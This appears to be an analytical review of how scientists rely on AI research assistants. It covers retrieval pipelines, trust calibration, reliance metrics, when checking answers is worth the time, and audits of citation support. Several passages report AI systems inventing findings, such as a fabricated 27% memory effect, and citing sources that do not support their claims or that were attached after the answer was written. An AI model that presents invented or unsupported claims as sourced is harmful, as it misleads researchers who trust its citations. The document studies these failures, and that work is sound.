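# Scientists' trust in AI research assistants: the effects of source display, answer wording and user controls

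## How AI research assistants answer questions, and what appropriate reliance means

An AI research assistant answers a scientist's questions from scientific literature or other specialist documents. It typically searches a body of papers, has a language model write an answer, and cites the papers it used. The scientist then has to use the answer, check it or discard it. Designers can try to help by showing the passages behind an answer, by wording it more or less confidently, or by letting users choose the sources. Judging whether these measures work requires a basic understanding of how the system produces an answer and a way to count what users do with it.

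The decision is hard because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Anthropic's AI model Claude, in April, to summarise a 2018 paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was in fact a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, which people wrote at workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory and contained no such figure, and the summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own, and remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. In his experience, newer models rarely invent references, but he now encounters summaries that claim more than their real sources do.

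### From a stack of papers to a cited answer

A common remedy for invented findings is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and has a language model write an answer from them. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system that research groups can run on their own machines, and reports how five astronomers fared with it on 31 documents from their field. One question required comparing two models that predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance. AquiLLM reported a 2.4-fold gap in bias between the two models, but the sources supported a 1.2-fold gap. The system can go wrong at several points in answering a question like this, and an interface can expose only some of them.

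Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each document, using character recognition for scanned pages, and cuts it into passages, or chunks. AquiLLM makes each passage 2,048 characters long, with an overlap of 384 characters between neighbouring passages. Any statement shorter than the overlap appears whole in at least one passage. A longer one may be split, which can separate a result from the condition under which it holds, or a table from its caption. Where the text is cut can matter a great deal. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites work on clinical decision support in which adaptive cutting reached 87% accuracy and fixed-size cutting 50%. Some systems do not hold the full text. The one in *SciRet* (2026) uses only titles and abstracts, so it cannot retrieve a number that appears only in a results table.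 An interface can show which documents the system holds and whether it has their full text, and it can let the user add or remove documents.

Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers (1,024 of them in AquiLLM), so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The same model converts the astronomer's question, and the system looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The distance between lists reflects only how similar a passage is to the question. A passage can be close without answering the question or being correct, and two papers on rival redshift models will be about equally close. An interface could not usefully show much of this step. It could print a similarity score beside each passage, but a reader might easily mistake that for the probability that the answer is correct.

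AquiLLM runs a second search alongside this one, matching three-character sequences, which should help with exact names and codes. Each search has a base setting of 12 passages, and the system triples the pool before sorting it. Even so, the astronomers got answers that wrongly reported information as missing from the collection. For broad questions, the system retrieved passages about the wrong astronomical survey. Sometimes, when a question was repeated, no search seemed to run. *Lit3R* (2026) describes a further difficulty with larger collections, such as its own 27,487 papers split into about 2.56 million passages. A question about a line of work often names only one of the papers involved, and the others can be far from the question in both wording and embeddings.

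Citations are little help with this kind of failure because they point only to what the system found. If the interface lists everything the system retrieved, including passages the answer does not cite, an expert may notice that the obvious paper is missing. A control for pinning sources would then let the expert add it. The interface could also state which survey the system took the question to be about, or warn that no search had run.

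A reranker, usually another model, then scores the candidates against the question, reorders them and keeps only the top few. According to *DeepEra* (2026), most rerankers still rely on surface similarity, which lets through passages that look relevant but have no logical bearing on the question. In the redshift comparison, for example, a passage reporting the bias of a third model could get through. At this stage, the interface could show the ranking and the passages that just missed the cutoff.

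The language model then receives the question and the surviving passages and writes an answer. Boscoe and colleagues class the 2.4-fold figure as an invented detail, which places the error at this step. They also found other kinds of error. When asked how a quantity named c_model_mag is computed, AquiLLM first answered that it could not find the method, then gave an explanation that the retrieved material did not support. Another answer gave the correct scientific trend but the wrong scatter value. The astronomers rated faithfulness to the sources on a five-point scale, giving factual look-ups an average of 4.17 and comparisons across sources 2.97. One of them said of the system that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart." The gap is large, but the exact numbers should not carry much weight because they come from five people in one research group rating answers to ten questions.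 The main things a designer can change at this step are answer framing, meaning the tone, expressed uncertainty and any supporting explanation, and generation settings such as temperature.

The last step is adding citations. To make this possible, each passage must carry the details of the paper it came from, as in the system that *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes. The prompt may then tell the model to put paragraph numbers after its statements, as in the chemistry demonstration in *Lit2Vec* (2026). AquiLLM also checks that every citation points to a passage the search returned. When the user clicks on a citation, a panel opens showing the document with the cited passage highlighted.

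That check rules out references to papers that do not exist. It does not establish that the passage backs the sentence (citation support) or that the passage influenced what the model wrote (citation faithfulness), a distinction drawn in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). A passage can support a sentence without having influenced it, because a model can write the answer first and then attach whatever passage looks close enough. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is attached this way. For the astronomer, support matters more than faithfulness. If the highlighted passage gives 1.2, she can correct the answer whatever the model did internally, but she has to open the panel and read the passage to do so.

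Even when a system shows its sources, users may not find it clear where the information came from. In *Engineering RAG Systems for Real-World Applications*, Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025) built five RAG systems and had 100 people try them. One system, for municipal records, displayed its references. Of the 22 people who tried it, ten found it clear where the information came from and ten found it unclear.

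### Trust, reliance and calibration

What the astronomer does next depends only partly on what she thinks of the system. The standard account comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, process control and similar machinery. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with a research assistant means accepting an answer, acting on it or leaving it unedited. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because setting it up takes too long. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time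 pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it.

The distinction matters because researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, and the scores predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported lower trust. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If this is typical, designing an assistant to maximise trust scores might discourage the checking that source displays are meant to support.

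Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See were concerned with both overtrust, where trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, where it falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See's account also includes resolution and specificity, which get less attention but are, I would argue, hard to do without. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An astronomer who trusts AquiLLM moderately for everything might be well calibrated on average, but one who trusts it for look-ups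 and distrusts it for comparisons will do better.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

Reliance is appropriate when a person relies on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong. The plainest way to measure this takes the two kinds of failure separately:

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, then works out the other ten questions alone and gets half of them right. The designers then introduce a new display that makes the user more careful.

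| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Rejected questions the user gets right alone | 5 | 12 |
| Questions correct at the end | 81 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |

The display leads the user to reject six more wrong answers and correct three of them, but also to reject eight more right answers and replace four of them with wrong ones. The user ends up with one fewer correct answer and has to work out 24 questions instead of ten. A study that measured only overreliance would report a striking success, because overreliance falls from 70% to 40%.

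The result depends heavily on how accurately the user answers without the assistant. If the user correctly answers a share q of the questions on which they reject the assistant's answer, the new display changes the total number of correct answers by 6q − 8(1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds about 57%. A specialist who gets 70% of those questions right would go from 83 correct answers to about 85 with the new display. The kind of error also matters. A scientist can often leave a question open instead of guessing, and may well prefer 24 open questions and eight accepted errors to ten open questions and 14 accepted errors, particularly if the errors would end up in a published paper.

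These measures leave out what the user would have answered without the assistant. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

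Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlights and 4.40 with them, so the trust ratings did not reflect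 the change in behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a stricter standard, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, and their participants did not meet it. In the 100-question example, the user with the old display scores 81 against the assistant's 80, which meets the standard if the user alone would have scored below 81. The new display does not meet it. Because a single question can change the result, a study that applies this standard needs a large sample.

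The two-step method also fits research assistants less well than it fits hotel reviews. A scientist who asks what scatter a paper reports usually has no answer in mind beforehand. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly object that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment beforehand, and that stating one may anchor people to it. Still, of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a sequential procedure of this sort. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, whose ability to recover after rejecting an answer may differ greatly from a specialist's.

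### Why lower trust is not better calibration

Reducing trust can leave users with fewer correct answers, even though people often accept wrong ones. Suppose a user accepts everything from the same assistant and so gets 80 of 100 questions correct. A warning then makes the user reject one answer in five, with no idea which ones deserve it. The user now accepts 80% of answers, which matches the assistant's reliability, and so looks perfectly calibrated on average. But the user has accepted 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and gets only ten of the 20 rejected questions right alone. Overreliance has fallen from 100% to 80%, but the total is now 74 correct, six fewer than before the warning.

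Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is right with probability p, and a person accepts a share A of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad, expected accuracy is

A·p + (1 − A)(1 − p)

Whenever p is above one half, this rises with A. Such a person does best by accepting every answer, and cannot expect to do better than the AI. Caution helps only when the person rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and the difference is large enough to make up for the right answers lost.

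Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split this into two quantities. They compare a real user with an ideal one who makes the best possible use of the same information. Reliance loss is what the ideal user would lose if forced to accept advice as often as the real user does. Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from accepting the wrong items. In the example of the warning, someone who also accepted 80 answers, but the right 80, would finish with 90. If the information on the screen was enough to pick those out, the whole gap between 74 and 90 is discrimination loss, and adjusting the user's general level of trust would not narrow it. If the information was not enough, no user could have reached 90, and it was reasonable to accept some of the wrong answers.

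The same confusion can arise when trust goes up. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice improved a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people more inclined to accept advice, with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice.

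## Theory: when a displayed source can improve a scientist's judgment

Like written explanations, a displayed source could make people more willing to accept an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Two arguments from decision theory help predict when a source will improve their judgment. The first is about how much the source reveals about the answer it accompanies, and the second is about whether a busy scientist has good reason to look at it.

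### What a source reveals about an answer

Suppose an assistant puts a citation on every answer and gets 80% of its answers right. An astronomer who sees a citation learns nothing about whether the answer is right, since she would have seen one either way. The same is true if citations appear on 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. In both cases, she should still think the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

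Reading the cited passage can tell her more. Say the passage supports the claim for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones then have support, while 8 right ones and 14 wrong ones lack it. Bayes' rule, which turns these rates into an updated probability, gives

P(right, given support) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 92%

P(right, given no support) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

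These results depend on the gap between 90% and 30%. If passages also seemed to support wrong answers 90% of the time, the estimate would go back to 80%. That could happen when a model adds its citations after writing the answer, because it may also find passages that seem to support its errors.

Readers can see at a glance that an answer has a citation, but they have to read the source to learn whether it supports the answer. People often skip this step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and even random citations can raise trust. People do not necessarily use more informative cues either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, the features of an explanation that predicted a right answer differed from the features that people trusted.

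Guo and colleagues call this problem discrimination loss, and they found a lot of it when they reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice, and explanations did not improve their results. Guo and colleagues calculate that most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. People also accepted advice too often, as the original researchers suspected, but correcting the overall rate would have gained them very little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than highlighting influential words, with similar reliance loss. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Deciding before they saw the advice brought their overall reliance closer to the ideal but left them slightly worse at choosing which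 advice to accept.

The main calculations probably exaggerate discrimination loss, because they compare people with an ideal user who has fitted the experimental data perfectly. But a more conservative calculation led to the same conclusions. The practical suggestion also seems sound: explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right, which is often different from describing how it reached its answer.

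Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's recommendation cannot change the decision of an ideal reasoner who already has both. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found a similar result in practice. Using the features of the cases it examined could have led to considerably better decisions than people made, but the explanations alone offered little improvement. Information that people lack seems to help more. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), AI models that contributed more of this information produced larger gains over people working alone.

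A retrieved passage has an advantage here because it saves an astronomer the search. She has probably forgotten the number or never seen the paper, but an ideal astronomer who had read and remembered every document would learn nothing from the passage.

### Explanations that make checking possible

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

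They illustrate this with two highlighted texts. In the first, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the source doesn't need to check anything else. In the second, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights some phrases of praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights look reasonable, and the reader would discover the mistake only by reading the whole review. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, and the reader may then reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

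Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. The pair did this in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations also did it. Such a clean split deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. For instance, two of the studies had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable in the successful study, where they were interactive, and as unverifiable in the other.

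A later fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), offers more independent support. On claims where the AI had low confidence but was right, showing raters only the evidence it had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On low-confidence claims where the AI was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a reliable difference. Other displays helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong. A research assistant cannot copy this evidence-only display exactly, since its users want an answer along with the evidence.

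Many questions to a research assistant resemble the one about Einstein. If the astronomer asks what scatter a paper reports, a single highlighted sentence can settle what the paper says. Comparing the bias of two redshift models is harder because she needs a figure for each model and needs to know that the papers measured bias in the same way. An accurate highlighted sentence from one paper may still leave her with most of the checking.

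Verification will usually be incomplete, so Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than the outcome. An astronomer who would be right 60% of the time on her own should accept an answer with a 92% chance of being right, even though some of those answers will be wrong, and reject one with a 36% chance. A student who would be right only 30% of the time should accept both.

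### When a check is worth the time

Even a source that would settle the matter is no use to someone who does not open it. Checking pays when

chance of error × chance the check finds it × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, a check takes five minutes and finds 70% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. A check then saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 8.4 minutes on average, more than the five minutes it takes. With a model that errs 5% of the time, a check saves only 2.1 minutes, so a sensible person skips it. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 12%.

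| Error rate | Minutes per check | Minutes saved per check | Worth checking? | Uncaught errors per 100 answers | Minutes lost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 8.4 | Yes | 6 | 860 |
| 11% | 5 | 4.6 | No | 11 | 660 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.1 | No | 5 | 300 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.1 | Yes | 1.5 | 190 |

The last column adds the time spent on checks to the time lost to uncaught errors. This total falls with each better model, but better models also give users good reason to check less, so users catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The user catches 14 of 20 errors with the 20% model and none of 5 with the 5% model, so the number that get through falls only from 6 to 5. More errors get through with the 11% model than with the 20% model. Higher stakes would make checking worthwhile even at a 5% error rate. If the number is going into a paper and a mistake would waste ten hours, a five-minute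 check saves 21 minutes on average.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a smoother version in which people choose how long to check. If the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with checking time, someone who checks optimally spends less time on a better model's answers but lets through the same number of errors per 100 answers, until the model is good enough that they stop checking. The exact result depends on the assumed detection curve.

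Some field evidence supports the general pattern. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with better AI put in less time and effort, and judged applicants less accurately, than those with worse AI. They knew how good their AI was, so they were not necessarily being careless. In the table, moving from the 20% model to the 11% model also produces more errors, even though the person in that example behaves rationally.

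Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested more directly whether people weigh effort against reward. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze among four candidates, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. The line made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares), presumably because tracing a line is far less work than solving such a maze. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people given them accepted more wrong answers than those shown the line. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none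 of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

The experiments show convincingly that overreliance depends on the effort of checking and the reward for it, but mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. The route crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who traced it carefully could be certain whether the answer was correct. Retrieved passages are rarely so conclusive. The participants were also online workers with little at stake.

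Still, this reasoning provides the best theoretical case for displaying sources, because they can make checking faster. If a highlighted passage cuts a check from five minutes to one, checking is worthwhile again at a 5% error rate (last row of the table), and the break-even error rate falls from 12% to about 2.4%. But the quick check must still find enough errors. If it found only 30% of them, it would save an average of 0.9 minutes at the 5% error rate, less than the minute it takes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed an AI agent's assumptions alongside the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

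A quick look can also help by showing where a longer check is needed. In the Bayes example, the error rate is 8% for answers with a supporting passage, below the break-even rate, and 64% for answers without one, far above it. Suppose the astronomer gives a further five-minute check only to the 22 unsupported answers in every 100, and it finds 70% of their errors. She loses about 722 minutes in all, compared with 860 if she checks everything, although she lets through about ten errors instead of six. Reading the passages is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 83 seconds per answer. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports a similar saving for AI tools in a regulated firm. When a tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring it to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance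 in 17 of 20 configurations.

Long answers reduce these savings because they contain more claims to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a text that is equally likely to have no errors or to contain two false claims. To be 80% confident that it has no errors, a reader has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80.

### Unknown error rates, shared costs and missing papers

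To apply the rule for checking, scientists need to know the assistant's error rate, and they may estimate it poorly. The closest evidence on experts concerns speed. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a trial in which experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had saved them time, when they had taken 19% longer. People can also misjudge an AI's accuracy from the errors they do see. According to earlier work cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a mistake on an easy task lowers people's estimate of an AI's accuracy more than a mistake on a hard one. Scientists might therefore overestimate the accuracy of an assistant that fails mainly at difficult comparisons.

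Someone who stops checking stops finding errors, so they have little chance to correct an inflated estimate. Warnings may be a weak substitute for experience. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites evidence that people who have experienced an automated aid's failures check it more than people who have only heard about them. By the method Lijo uses, a scientist would have to check 24 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 12%. For a threshold of 0.85%, which Lijo calculates for errors that waste ten hours, the scientist would have to check 352. They would have to do this separately for look-ups and comparisons, because the error rates of the two tasks can differ widely.

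When in doubt, checking too much is safer than checking too little. In Lijo's example, someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while someone who overestimates it tenfold loses about seven. Qi and Wang find a similar asymmetry in a different model. Improving an AI that people overrate can worsen their joint performance, while improving one they underrate still helps, but more slowly.

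The 70% detection rate is another weak point, and it may well fall as models improve and errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment they missed more than half when 10% of cases were targets. Expertise helps, but not enough to guarantee 70%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of mammogram readings in which very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time, but only 45.5% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong rating. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they check only what looks suspicious, and people who do this will tend to miss errors that look normal.

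A scientist has less reason to check an answer when other people would lose much of the time wasted by an uncaught error. If the astronomer would lose only 20 of the 60 minutes, and her co-authors and readers the rest, a check at a 20% error rate saves her 2.8 minutes on average but takes her five. She therefore has reason to skip it, although it would save the group 8.4 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a worker in this position can produce results that are worse for the institution with AI than without it, even if she judges her own interests correctly. Science may be especially exposed to this problem because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out, every later reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work of checking it.

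Better models make this harder to fix with incentives. A five-minute check is worth the astronomer's while only if an uncaught error would lose her at least 36 minutes of her own time at a 20% error rate, 143 minutes at 5% and 714 minutes at 1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. A source display that makes checks quicker would lower these thresholds, whoever bears the losses from errors.

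I think omissions are the most serious difficulty for source displays, because easier checks and better incentives do little about them. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is closest. Highlighting a path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that the paths to the other exits are longer. They expect this display to help little, and think that showing the shortest path to every exit would work. Similarly, an assistant might say that a redshift model has the lowest bias and cite a passage that gives the figure correctly, without having retrieved the paper on a better model.

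In the Bayes example, suppose 10 of the 20 wrong answers are wrong only because they leave something out, and the cited passages support these 10 as often as they support right answers. Twelve wrong answers then have support instead of six, and a supporting passage raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 86%, instead of 92%. An astronomer who knows the field may notice that a paper is missing, but nothing in the passage would prompt her to look for it.

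## Audits: how often cited sources support the answer

The Bayes example assumed that cited passages support 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. To check assumptions like these, an auditor collects a system's answers, follows the citations and judges whether the sources support the answers. The rates differ across recent audits, but in most of them a large share of citations do not support the answer, usually because the source is real and on the right topic but does not contain the claim.

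### How an audit counts support

The auditor splits each answer into statements and sets aside any that need no source, such as introductions. The rest go to a grader, who compares each statement with the sources it cites. The grader is usually a language model because the job is so large. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, needed about 80,000 such judgments to audit nine public systems. Two scores then summarise the results:

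Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Suppose the astronomer's assistant makes five claims about two redshift models:

| Statement | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A has low bias | Paper 1 | Yes |
| Model B has 2.4 times the bias of model A | Paper 2 | No, it gives 1.2 times |
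| Both models learned from the same survey | Papers 1 and 2 | Yes, both do |
| Bias grows for faint galaxies | None | – |
| Model A runs faster | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Only two of the five statements have full support, so recall is 40%. An astronomer who clicked on a few citations would probably overestimate how well the answer is supported, because she would not be checking the statements that have no citation. A system can also raise its precision by citing only its safest claims.

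Some auditors apply these definitions more strictly than others. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, gives an uncited factual claim a recall score of zero, but its precision test checks only whether the cited snippet supports some key points of the statement. Under that test, the wrong 2.4 could pass because Paper 2 does report that model B has more bias, and precision would rise to 100%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues add a thoroughness score, which is the share of possible supporting citations that the answer gives. In their example, four of seven citations are accurate, but the listed sources could have supported the statements in ten places, so thoroughness is 40%.

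### Real sources that do not support the claim

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent audit, *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten AI models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, covering subjects from medicine and law to programming. They then downloaded the cited pages and had a language model grade 761,495 citations.

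In 30.6% of cases, the sentence did not reflect its cited source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. The grading scale had five levels to allow for partial distortions, such as an answer that drops a qualifier or reverses the direction of an effect, but most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated. Overstated findings therefore seem less common than claims that are missing from the source, although graders may also overlook overstatements more easily. For example, an answer might say that a redshift model has low bias when the paper reports low bias only for bright galaxies.

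Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was a suitable type for the question, and 27.1% were not. A personal blog cited for a medical question would fail, even if the answer reported it accurately. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, and research papers only 8.8%. Models that chose suitable sources more often were often worse at reporting them accurately. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misreported few sources but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. An assistant that searches only scientific papers avoids blogs, but it can still cite a small, outdated or barely relevant study. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that judging whether a source is adequate requires details such as its study design, date and population, which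 an ordinary citation does not display.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave most long answers with an error. Claude Sonnet misreported its source in 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such error. If errors were independent, about 83% of answers of that length would contain one. The actual figure may be lower partly because answers vary in length, but errors probably also cluster in particular answers. If they do, a reader who finds one bad citation has good reason to check the others. When all kinds of failure are counted, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model.

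These rates may not apply to scientists' questions. Seo and colleagues chose communities where companies have an interest in shaping opinion, which probably increases the number of poor sources. They could download only 58% of the cited pages, and they regard their failure rates as lower bounds because the missing pages were mostly forums. This reasoning is convincing for the rate of unsuitable sources, but less so for the rate of misreported ones.

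### What has changed since 2023

Seo and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Invented sources were also a major worry at the time. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI describes an early version of SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical answers. It covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four models invented a significant share of their web addresses, but the fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that GPT-4o often gave inaccurate or non-existent citations when answering scientific questions.

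Models that can search the web now mostly cite links that work. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link out of 2,159. A dead link doesn't always mean the source was invented. Seo and colleagues describe a model that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had gone offline months earlier.

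Bibliographic details are less reliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and found that only 49.34% of citations fully matched the record in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. A typing error counted as a mismatch just as a wrong paper did, so the mismatch rate overstates how many references were useless. But the graders did not check whether the cited studies supported the claims, so even a fully matching citation could be to a study that does not.

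The main weakness is still that cited sources often don't support the claims. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the commercial models' sources were on the right topic at least 80% of the time but supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. The improvement since 2023 is hard to measure because the systems now write much longer reports and the auditors used different rules. The models in these audits date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

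### Why longer research can produce worse citations

More searching seems to make citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not notice the decline.

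The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. The grader counted uncertain claims as unsupported. The audit also treated a citation at the end of a passage as applying to every uncited sentence before it, which could penalise long reports for sentences the citation was not meant to support. The models' success rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each model may have answered only about 30 of the audit's 130 questions.

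Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, offer a plausible explanation for the decline. They examined three open-source deep-research systems, each made up of several AI agents. Searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked samples of each agent's sentences against the material it had received. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for summaries that combined several documents. The astronomers who tried AquiLLM noticed a similar difference between look-ups and comparisons.

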